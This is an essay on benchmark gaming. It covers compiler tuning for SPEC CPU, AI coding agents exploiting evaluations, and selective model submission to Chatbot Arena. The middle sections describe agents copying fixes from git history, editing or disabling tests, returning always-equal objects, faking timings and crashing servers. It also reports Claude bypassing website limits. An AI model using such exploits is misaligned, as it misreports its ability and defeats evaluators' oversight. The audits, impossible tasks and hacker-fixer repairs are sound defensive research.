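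Common settings also can't stop a compiler from recognising a benchmark and treating it differently from the other programs. A tester can use identical settings throughout and still get an inflated base score.

### The 2024 ruling on Intel's compiler

In February 2024, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported that SPEC had added a note to many published results. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the total at more than 2,600, mostly for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors. The testers had used versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of Intel's compiler.

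The note concerned xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. SPEC had ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change that would help few other programs. SPEC would no longer publish results that relied on this optimisation, but it kept the old ones for historical reference. The note doesn't describe the optimisation, so outsiders cannot easily check the ruling.

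Michael Larabel of the website Phoronix estimated that the optimisation could add 9% to the integer speed score, which measures how fast a machine finishes one copy of each program. He estimated a gain of about 4% for the rate score, which measures how much work a machine does when it runs many copies at once, according to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*. Each score averages ten programs, so xalancbmk would have run about 2.4 times as fast in the speed test and 1.5 times as fast in the rate test.

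ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared one of the flagged results with a result for a newer, slightly faster Intel processor, tested with a later compiler that lacked the optimisation. The newer processor scored higher on nine of the ten programs and lower only on xalancbmk. The servers came from different manufacturers, but hardware differences are unlikely to explain a lower score on just that program.

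SPEC did not correct the scores. For example, SPEC (2023) still gives an xFusion server a base rate score of 282, with the note attached. If Larabel's 4% applies to this machine, the score would have been about 271 without the optimisation. SPEC also publishes the ratio for each program, so readers can recalculate the score without xalancbmk, which gives 267. That figure is comparable only with other machines' scores on the same nine programs.

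An exact correction would have required repeating thousands of tests with a different compiler. Maintainers of AI leaderboards face a similar choice about whether to re-score old results, though they can often do it without rebuilding a server. SPEC had labelled outdated results before. *SPEC CPU Benchmarks* (Gray, 1996) announced that the last SPEC92 results in SPEC's newsletter would carry the word "OBSOLETE".

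Annotating the results also avoided harshly penalising the wrong companies. Server makers such as xFusion and HPE had submitted them, and may not have known how Intel's compiler produced its instructions. But the ruling did Intel little harm beyond bad publicity, because Intel had already removed the optimisation and its next generation of processors was on sale. The ruling also came too late to warn buyers who relied on inflated scores in 2023.

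### How SPEC identifies a benchmark special

SPEC calls a prohibited optimisation a "benchmark special". In the rules for SPEC CPU 2026, the suite it released in May 2026, SPEC defines this as a method "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" that would not reasonably apply to independently written code in real programs. A real program must be of production quality and in wide use. The rules set out four tests:

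- **Test A** identifies a special. A company fails if its compiler recognises a benchmark by its name or other SPEC-specific information, contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or relies on information that could only have come from the benchmark.
- **Test B** clears an optimisation. It must work on at least one independent real program and make it more than 1.75% faster, comparing the median of 10 runs with the optimisation switched on and 10 with it off.
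- **Test C** lists signs of a special, such as conditions so specific that real programs would not reasonably meet them.
- **Test D** lists signs that an optimisation is acceptable. It may help many programs of a common type, for example, or the maintainers of a community compiler may have adopted it.

SPEC describes tests A and B as objective, and C and D as subjective. An optimisation is a special if someone demonstrates only A, but not if they demonstrate only B. If both A and B are met, or neither is, SPEC uses the subjective tests to decide. The committee can also review unusual cases in which the definition and the tests seem to disagree.

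Suppose that a benchmark searches a library catalogue for books from a given year. Each book's record takes up 48 bytes, of which the year is only four. A compiler writer notices that the processor wastes time fetching whole records, and makes the compiler store all the years side by side. A processor that fetches 64 bytes at a time then gets 16 years at once instead of one or two. Whether SPEC allows this depends on when the compiler does it:

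| The compiler rearranges the data | A met? | B met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it finds a function name from the benchmark | Yes | No | Banned |
| Whenever it expects a benefit; a widely used mail program becomes 3% faster | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Only for 48-byte records with the year in the same position; a payroll program happens to match and becomes 2% faster | Yes | Yes | C and D decide |
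| Whenever it expects a benefit, but the largest gain on a real program is 1.2% | No | No | C and D decide |

In the third case, the committee would have good reason to ban the optimisation. The optimisation would work just as well on records of 40 or 56 bytes, so the narrow condition has no technical purpose. In the fourth case, the company could point out that many programs search records this way and write a small demonstration program that gained 5%, although SPEC gives such programs less weight than real ones.

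The second case is acceptable even though the compiler writer got the idea from the benchmark. Mashey thought it was good for companies to use benchmarks to find weaknesses in their compilers, as long as the repair helped other programs. His example of a practice "over the edge", which Test A covers exactly, was a compiler that looked for the word "DONGARRA" in a program. If it found the word, it assumed the program was the Linpack benchmark and used perfect instructions prepared for it.

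The tests would not have prevented the trouble with matrix300, because cache blocking would easily have passed test B. The new suite already has a milder version of the same problem. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared two versions of LLVM, an open-source compiler, on three machines. The newer version made sealcrypto, a program that searches encrypted data, between 63% and 129% faster. Sealcrypto is one of 14 programs in its suite, so on the machine with the 129% gain, it raised the average by about 6%, which was nearly all of the improvement. Nobody has accused LLVM's developers of targeting the benchmark, and ServeTheHome could not identify the change responsible.

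### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which specify in advance exactly what people may do, from standards, which leave more to later judgment. Speed limits and basketball's shot clock are rules, while the duty to drive carefully and badminton's requirement to use one's best efforts are standards. Of SPEC's tests, A and B work mostly as rules, and C and D as standards.

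Precise rules are especially useful to SPEC because its judges work for rival companies. A committee member from AMD has an interest in finding fault with Intel's compiler, and vice versa. A measured gain of 1.75% leaves less room for that interest to affect the decision. A company can also check whether its own optimisation meets the rules before spending months on it, instead of guessing what its rivals will think.

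But a precise rule also shows competitors the least they have to do. Test B requires only one program, so a company can search through thousands until it finds one that gains enough. If running times vary by about 1% from run to run, an optimisation with no real effect would appear to clear the threshold by chance about once in 2,000 programs. SPEC can guard against this by repeating the measurement, because it must be able to review the program's source code and test data.

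Exact wording creates loopholes too. In the third catalogue example, the company might argue that its 48-byte condition did not depend on information that could "only" have come from the benchmark, because the payroll program's records are the same length. If the committee agreed, the optimisation would meet only test B and would be allowed.

A broad standard is harder to get round in this way, because the committee can ask what the narrow condition is for. It can also cover methods nobody foresaw when SPEC wrote the rules. But companies can't be sure in advance how the committee will rule, and the losing side may suspect its rivals' motives. SPEC's earlier ban on software designed for its benchmarks was a broad standard, and SPEC's members could not agree whether to apply it to particular optimisations.

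SPEC's compromise seems sensible because the precise tests settle the clearest cases and the committee uses its judgment where the evidence conflicts or is missing. The rest of its rulebook works similarly. Specific rules normally override the general statement of fair benchmarking at the start, but members return to that statement when the specific rules are ambiguous, contradictory or obsolete.

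### Honest testers and suspicious rivals

Companies usually test their own machines. SPEC employs no independent auditor and assumes that the tester "is honest". It requires testers to describe the hardware, software and settings in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result, and it relies on other members' interest in checking.

Members review results before SPEC posts them on its website. Companies may also publish results elsewhere without review, but any SPEC member can then demand the full record of the test, which the company must supply within ten working days. SPEC gives the example of a company that advertises a score of 1,000 without mentioning that it used 50 chips. A rival that obtains the record may publicize the chip count and point out that its own machine scored 999 with 25. If a result seems to break the rules, SPEC can investigate and require a new test.

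Rivals have the expertise and the motive to find exploits, and Mashey believed that engineers at Motorola or IBM had discovered Intel's faulty eqntott code. But the xalancbmk case shows the limits of this system, since SPEC published more than 2,600 results on its website before it attached the notes. Reviewers can see which compiler and settings a tester used, but not necessarily how the compiler recognises a pattern in the code.

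SPEC also tries to make tuning less worthwhile by replacing its programs, which it has described as "providing a moving target". It replaced each of its first two suites within four years, but SPEC CPU 2017 remained the current suite for almost nine, which gave compiler writers much longer to study it. About three-quarters of the programs in the 2026 suite are new, and the others have heavily revised workloads. The drawback is that nobody can convert old scores into new ones.

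SPEC stopped accepting results for the 2017 suite on 3 November 2026. Companies may still publish results themselves, as IBM did with its SPEC89 score in 1992, but SPEC (2026) now requires them to state plainly that the suite has been retired.

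## Coding-agent benchmarks and the repair of exploited tasks

Engineers who tune a compiler for a SPEC program do so before the test, but an AI agent can find an exploit during the test because it can run commands, read files and sometimes search the web. Benchmarks for coding agents are especially vulnerable because many of them reuse bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the agent may be able to find the fix.

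### How SWE-bench Pro sets and grades a task

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI built a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from the histories of 41 software projects. Programmers save changes to a project as commits, each of which records the state of every file. Deng and colleagues looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the later one resolved an issue, such as a bug or a missing feature. They separated the later commit's new tests from its other changes, which became the reference solution. Reference solutions average 107 lines across four files.

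The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with all the software needed to run the code, and starts with the project as it was before the change. It receives a description of the problem and a list of requirements, and it can edit files and run commands. The verifier then runs tests to check that those that failed before the change now pass and that those that passed before still do. The benchmark withholds the new tests from the agent.

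Git, the program that manages commits, keeps a project's history in a hidden folder next to its files. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original setup reset the visible files to the earlier commit but left the full history in place. That history could include the commit with the solution, so an agent could list all the commits with one command and print the solution with another.

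Luo and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.6 had to write a module for managing users on network switches. The agent found a commit whose title named that module, printed the finished file and its tests, and submitted a nearly identical file with small differences in wording and quotation marks.

Users had reported the same leak in the older SWE-bench in September 2025, the month Deng and colleagues published their benchmark. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists later reports from SWE-bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

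To keep models from memorising the answers, Deng and colleagues chose public projects with licences that discourage companies from using the code as training data, and they kept 1,134 of the tasks private. These measures make memorisation less likely, but they don't stop an agent from reading the solution during the test.

According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. No one could tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from better programming.

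### A definition that ignores intent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

This definition does not require a model to break a stated rule or to understand that the evaluator would object. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, explains that an unintended solution makes the score misleading whatever the model intended. It also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that doesn't. Evaluators who use this definition don't have to judge intent, as badminton officials did in 2012 when they had to decide whether players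 were trying.

CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which the model finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the scoring. It found both in its own records of agents' runs on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Some agents installed newer versions of the software that already contained the fix, and others disabled the checks that their code was failing. Solution contamination occurred in at least 0.1% of the records and grader gaming in at least 0.2%.

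Grader gaming was more common on CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through a particular security flaw. In at least 4.8% of the records, the agent passed by crashing the server with a generic attack instead.

### How Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passes

One way to find exploits is to read the records of attempts that passed. Luo and colleagues, who also work at Scale AI, examined 3,810 such attempts. The attempts came from 29 combinations of a model and a benchmark, spread over five benchmarks. The audit used four steps:

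1. A program scans the record for warning signs, such as commands that read the git history or connections to outside websites. If the agent looked at the history, the program compares what it saw with what it submitted.
2. An AI judge reads the record, the warning signs and the submission. It labels the pass legitimate, unearned, or a violation (an unearned pass with evidence of deliberate exploitation). Without evidence of a problem, the pass counts as legitimate.
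3. Another AI judge challenges that label. If the label was legitimate, this judge looks for a violation without knowing the earlier verdict. Otherwise, it sees the reasoning and checks whether the evidence supports it.
4. If the two judges disagree, a different AI model decides. This changed 7.9% of the cases.

The two researchers who labelled 39 attempts by hand, choosing from three labels, agreed on 31 of them, and the AI judges matched all 31. That is encouraging, but the cases on which two people agree are probably easier to label. Even for those cases, the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%, because the sample is small. One researcher was consistently harsher than the other, so an attempt's label depends partly on who assigns it.

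The results for SWE-bench Pro varied enormously. Luo and colleagues compared each company's models on largely the same tasks, and counted a task only if the model had passed it:

| Model | Passed tasks | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
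| GPT-5.1 Codex (OpenAI) | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

On the other four benchmarks, no model had a violation rate above 13%. SWE-bench Pro accounted for 138 of the 196 violations in the full audit, mostly because of the git history.

Some violations elsewhere were more inventive. One Terminal-Bench task required a program that could beat others in Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other. The simulator derived its random numbers from the contents of the competing programs. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited this by trying 32 values of a number that had no effect on how its program worked and keeping the one that produced the luckiest matches.

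### Why the rates do not describe the models

Luo and colleagues warn against concluding that Fable 5 cheated and GPT-6 Astra is honest, mainly because the models did not all have the same opportunities to cheat. Some runs may have allowed access to the git history or the internet while others did not, and the researchers kept each configuration as they found it. Anthropic's models also ran in a different harness from OpenAI's. A safer setup could therefore explain part of the fall in the newest models' rates.

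The set of passed tasks also changed, because a model that stops exploiting a task and cannot solve it honestly fails, and the task drops out of the calculation. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the shared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 67%, so this change in the set of tasks explains only about seven points of the drop from 73% to 11%.

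Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, while the two Fable models had one. Because a single violation in any passing attempt was enough to count, the extra attempts would tend to raise Opus 4.7's rate, so they cannot explain why Fable 5's was so much higher.

The audit shows that raw scores can rank models in the wrong order. In the full sample of 70 tasks, Fable 5 passed 52 and Fable 5.1 passed only 36, but the judges considered just 13 of Fable 5's passes legitimate, compared with 32 of Fable 5.1's. Likewise, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 104 of its tasks, 31 of them legitimately, while GPT-6 Astra passed 96 tasks, 92 of them legitimately.

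However, a model that passes a task by exploiting it may still be able to solve it legitimately. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor restricted access to the git history and the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to gmagazine. If the model could have solved those tasks only by retrieving the fix, its score would have fallen by about 55 points instead of 14.

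### How much an audit can miss

Auditing works on benchmarks that are already in use, and it shows which exploits have affected real scores. But reviewers cannot find an exploit this way until a competitor has used it, and they may overlook it even then.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much and then correcting their false alarms by hand. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable once they had the intended solution to each task. Before that, they tended to flag legitimate solutions to security puzzles, where the answer can be hidden in many ways.

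*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was very good at detecting clear cases on short programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. Cheating is harder to detect in larger projects. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested AI monitors on attempts known to be cheating, and the monitors caught 86–89% of them on short problems but only 42–65% on tasks from SWE-bench. An audit that missed as many as the monitors did on SWE-bench would greatly understate the problem. Reading the git history is probably easier to catch than most exploits, though, because the command appears in the record.

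### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong and colleagues could be sure which attempts were cheating because they had made ordinary tasks impossible by changing the tests to contradict the instructions. In one task, the agent must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For one set of inputs the right answer is two, but the altered test requires three. A correct program fails, so any program that passes must violate the instructions.

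The researchers made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, as in the counting example. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that requires a different answer to the same question. An AI model wrote the changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the original fix or with the code unchanged.

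The agents could read and edit the tests, but they had instructions not to edit them, and to stop and explain if a test seemed wrong. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short problems.

Some agents edited the tests. Others returned an object that evaluated as equal to anything the test compared it with, or counted how often the test had called their function and changed the answer accordingly.

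Instructions greatly affected how often agents cheated. On the conflicting short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest one. The loosest prompt told agents to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that prioritized the tests was still following one of the two instructions. Letting agents end the task by asking for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

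This method's strength is that any pass is clear evidence of cheating, because honest work cannot succeed. But most benchmarks don't put agents in that situation, and the method can't measure how much cheating has inflated a published score.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids the first problem by keeping the tasks solvable and planting shortcuts in them, such as a folder with a hidden solution. Opening the folder proves that the agent took the shortcut. Agents may also use exploits that nobody planted, so the measured rate of exploitation is a minimum.

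### Attacking the benchmark first

An organiser can also look for exploits before any competitor does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an AI system that does this. BenchJack maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches the code for eight common types of flaw, and writes an exploit to prove that the flaws matter. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under evaluation.

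BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. It produced a working exploit for each, and on nine of them it got a nearly perfect score without solving any tasks.

Wang and colleagues had first built an exploit for SWE-bench by hand, using only nine lines of code. SWE-bench runs its tests in a container that includes the agent's changes, and the testing program automatically loads any settings file with a particular name. An agent can create that file and use it to change every test result to a pass. SWE-bench restores its own test files before grading but leaves new files like this one in place.

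The number of exploits an attacker finds depends partly on whether it can read the verifier's code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to cheat on 1,968 tasks without access to that code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they succeeded on 13 of 89 tasks, whereas BenchJack, which could study the code, exploited almost all of Terminal-Bench. The result without code access is a better guide to what competitors will find in the near future, and BenchJack's result is a better guide to what they could eventually find.

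Neither figure shows what competitors have already done. Agents on SWE-bench Pro mostly read the git history, which is much simpler than rewriting test results. An organiser who has a long list of a benchmark's flaws still needs an audit to learn which ones have distorted the scores.

### Closing a route and closing a channel

Luo and colleagues also repaired three of the tasks they had audited, and they describe how a repair can fail. They distinguish a route, a particular way to reach protected information, from the channel, the broader means of access behind it. For example, a web address is a route, and the internet connection is the channel. A repair achieves route closure if repeating the recorded exploit no longer works. It achieves "empirical channel closure" if new, unrestricted attempts also fail to reach the information.

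A repair to an exploited task has to change what the agent can reach. One SWE-bench Pro task asked for a function that chooses a suitable language setting, and the agent copied the solution from the git history. The task's configuration also named the solution's commit, but in a field that the test software ignored, so deleting that field would have looked like a repair without fixing anything. The effective repair replaced the container with one whose history no longer included the solution. The command the agent had used to get the solution then failed, and new attempts passed without copying it.

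**Different agents may exploit the same task in different ways.** A task in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, asked for a technical description of an industrial robot, based on three-dimensional models of its parts. Three AI models each found an existing description online, in different places. Blocking one address would have left the others open, so the researchers cut off network access. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed, by Fable 5, which worked out the positions of the joints from the shapes of the parts.

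**Repeating the old exploit is not enough to test a repair.** An early repair to a second SWE-bench Pro task blocked the git command from the recorded exploit but left a copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the container. The task appeared safe because the old command no longer worked, but one of seven new attempts read the copy. After the researchers removed it, further attempts by two models did not reach the protected material, and one of them passed honestly.

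SPEC can face a similar difficulty, since a rule against one special optimisation may leave an equivalent one available. The organiser of an AI benchmark can test for this by running new attempts, but a few attempts give little assurance. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding an alternative route, eight attempts will all miss it about 29% of the time. The organiser would need 20 attempts to bring that below 5%. Luo and colleagues accept that their result applies only to the agents and the number of attempts they tested. Three tasks are also too few to show how often repairs succeed.

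Organisers sometimes expose the answers themselves. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark about finding information in workplace messages and code, gave agents an access token for private files on GitHub. The token also gave access to the folder containing the reference answers, and a few agents went straight to that folder.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Repairing tasks one at a time is slow. Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated the work with three AI agents:

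- The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task.
- The fixer changes the verifier to block any exploit that worked.
- The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the change.

The cycle then repeats, because blocking one exploit often leads the hacker to another. Like the Magic designers' bans on likely successors, the system is meant to block the next exploit before competitors adopt it.

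The researchers tried this on KernelBench, which tests whether AI models can write fast programs for graphics chips. Its score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. One known exploit changes the clock so that the submission seems to take no time. During the loop, the hacker also inflated the reference program's running time. It found the program in the computer's memory and made it do a large amount of pointless work, achieving an apparent speed-up of 93,862 times.

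The hacker and fixer both used Gemini 3 Flash. The final attacks came from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read the verifier's code. Some of these attacks followed exploits that other people had published, and in the rest the model had no hints:

| | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal-Bench before | Terminal-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published exploits that worked | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
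| Attacks without hints that worked | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

Claude Opus 4.7's success rate without hints on KernelBench also fell from 61% to zero. A weaker model can therefore protect a benchmark against a stronger one, at least if the weaker model can read the verifier and the stronger one can't.

Results were probably better on KernelBench because its structure is simpler. Its tasks share one verifier, so a defence the fixer wrote for one task protected all the others. Tasks in Terminal-Bench vary much more, and its published exploits came from human researchers, whose ideas the AI hacker often missed.

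Reaching 98% for honest attempts on KernelBench also took an extra step. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with the benchmark's own reference program, which didn't use the standard function for loading custom code that most honest submissions use. The fixer blocked this function along with the exploits, and the reference program still passed. In a later round, one of the fixer's own tests exposed the mistake and the fixer narrowed the defence, but it then copied the broad version back from other tasks. The final verifier rejected every attack and every honest attempt. The researchers then showed the fixer some of the failed honest attempts and told it to relax its defences. Honest attempts passed again, and the attacks still failed.

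*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) adds a judge that examines each of the hacker's successes. If the hacker has actually solved the task, the fixer never receives the attempt as an exploit to block.

### When repeated patching fails

Wang and colleagues also paired BenchJack with an AI agent that repaired the flaws it found. After one round of repairs, almost none of the original exploits worked. But BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again, and the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

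The researchers continued with the four benchmarks that were more secure. After three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen from nearly 100% to under 10% in AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro, and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld. These are good results, but BenchJack's loop has only an attacker and a defender, with no solver to check that correct solutions still pass. The KernelBench experience shows why that check matters, since a verifier can also reduce exploitable tasks to zero by rejecting every solution.

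Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to basic design. If the agent and the verifier run in the same process, the agent can interfere with any check a patch adds, so the organiser has to separate the agent from the verifier.

Some newer benchmarks, such as *Multi-step SWE* (2026), treat the agent's code as potentially hostile. The *Multi-step SWE* verifier rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that can neither change the score nor read the expected answers. For some tasks it also alters publicly available tests so that an agent cannot pass by memorising the answers. The developers attacked their own verifiers before release. Such testing does not stop agents from trying to cheat. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) was also reviewed for exploits by its developers, and agents still tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts.

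### What repairs cost

A repaired task may be much harder than its organiser realised. Nobody knew how hard the robot task was while the models could download the answer. A task with a pass rate of one in nine is still useful, because it can distinguish strong models from weak ones. But if no model passes, the organiser can't easily tell whether the task is very hard or broken.

Repairs can also reject honest work. On Terminal-Bench, the hacker-fixer loop cut the pass rate for honest attempts by 11 percentage points. In one task, agents had to debug a statistical program, and some cheated by falsely reporting that its calculation had finished. The fixer added a check that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The check stopped the cheating but also rejected agents that had used a slightly different, reasonable method.

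A few tasks cannot be repaired. One required the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside a container, the verifier cannot distinguish this from ordinary deletion, so the organiser would have to change the testing environment or drop the task.

Cutting off the network makes a test less like ordinary programming, because programmers normally use the internet. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. It decided to run its coding tests offline, but to allow software installation and a list of approved websites in its security tests. An offline test still measures programming, but it measures less of an agent's ability to find and use outside help. Some of that ability is valuable at work, where an employer may want the agent to copy an existing fix.

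The Center for AI Safety tried a narrower repair. It hid the original git history until grading, gave the agent a new history with a single commit, and blocked GitHub's main addresses. The agent can still use the rest of the internet, but other sites may host copies of the same code, and the center warns that its fixes may be incomplete.

Stating the rules more clearly takes less work. *Coding or Cheating?* cites findings that agents keep looking for answers after they lose network access, but do so less when the prompt names the forbidden sources. CAISI rewrote its CVE-Bench instructions to let agents download the target's source code but require them to use the specified flaw. An attempt that crashes the server by other means now counts as a failure.

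An unenforced rule would work no better than basketball's "honor system" and would give an advantage to models that ignore instructions. CAISI therefore recommends checking the records and failing any attempt that breaks a rule.

Repairs make scores harder to compare when evaluators adopt them separately. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) used its own altered version of SWE-bench Pro's official container, which kept the model from seeing the answers in the git history. The change probably made the model's score more meaningful, but a rival who used the official container had an easier test.

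Evaluators sometimes cut off internet access for reasons that have little to do with scores. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. The suspension protects the sites' owners, but while it lasts, Anthropic's evaluations cannot directly show how Claude behaves on the live web.

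## Chatbot Arena and the rules for submitting to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, uses visitors' votes to judge AI models' answers, whereas a coding benchmark uses a program. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The organisation behind the site was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. AI companies advertise their leaderboard scores, and the site's rules for entering models gave some of them a way to raise those scores.

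### How votes become a ranking

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a positive strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Arena finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a points scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

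### Two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta released.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. It was still a respectable model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models at its release.

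In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the company's results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### Publishing the best of 27

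Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before the release. In battles from January to March 2025, they also found ten private versions from Google and none from academic labs. Arena published a score only for the version a company chose to release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

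This practice inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. Each score contains some random error, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. A company that picks the highest score also picks the luckiest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score is too high by these amounts on average:

| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess in points, if one standard error is 11 |
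|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A standard error of 11 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The published margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are the usual 95% intervals.

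LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose between the two scores can publish whichever came out higher by chance.

LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, although another passage gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about six points, so the best of 50 equal versions would score about 14 points too high. The standard error would have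 to be 65 for luck alone to add 100 points with ten versions.

Real versions of a model can differ in quality, however. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so part of it is probably real. LMArena argues that private testing is useful for this reason, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This argument holds only to the extent that the model voters prefer is the best one, and Llama 4 gives reason to doubt that.

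Versions of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a company gains less from luck when it picks the best one. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions may be equivalent to as few as five independent ones or as many as 19, depending on how similar they are. Outsiders don't know how many versions a company tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried without undermining its published lead.

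They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. Assuming versions are moderately similar, a lead of 3.01 standard errors still counted as evidence with 27 hidden versions, while a lead of 1.81 did not with only three. But most leads were too small for hidden versions to matter, since 391 of the 394 leads between neighbouring models lacked statistical support even if each company had tested only one version.

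### Unequal access to questions and votes

Private testing also gives a company data. Each battle sends a visitor's question to the competing models, and a company that runs its own model can keep the question and train on it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

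LMArena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides counted different sets of models. Singh and colleagues' figure, 8.9% in their paper, covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

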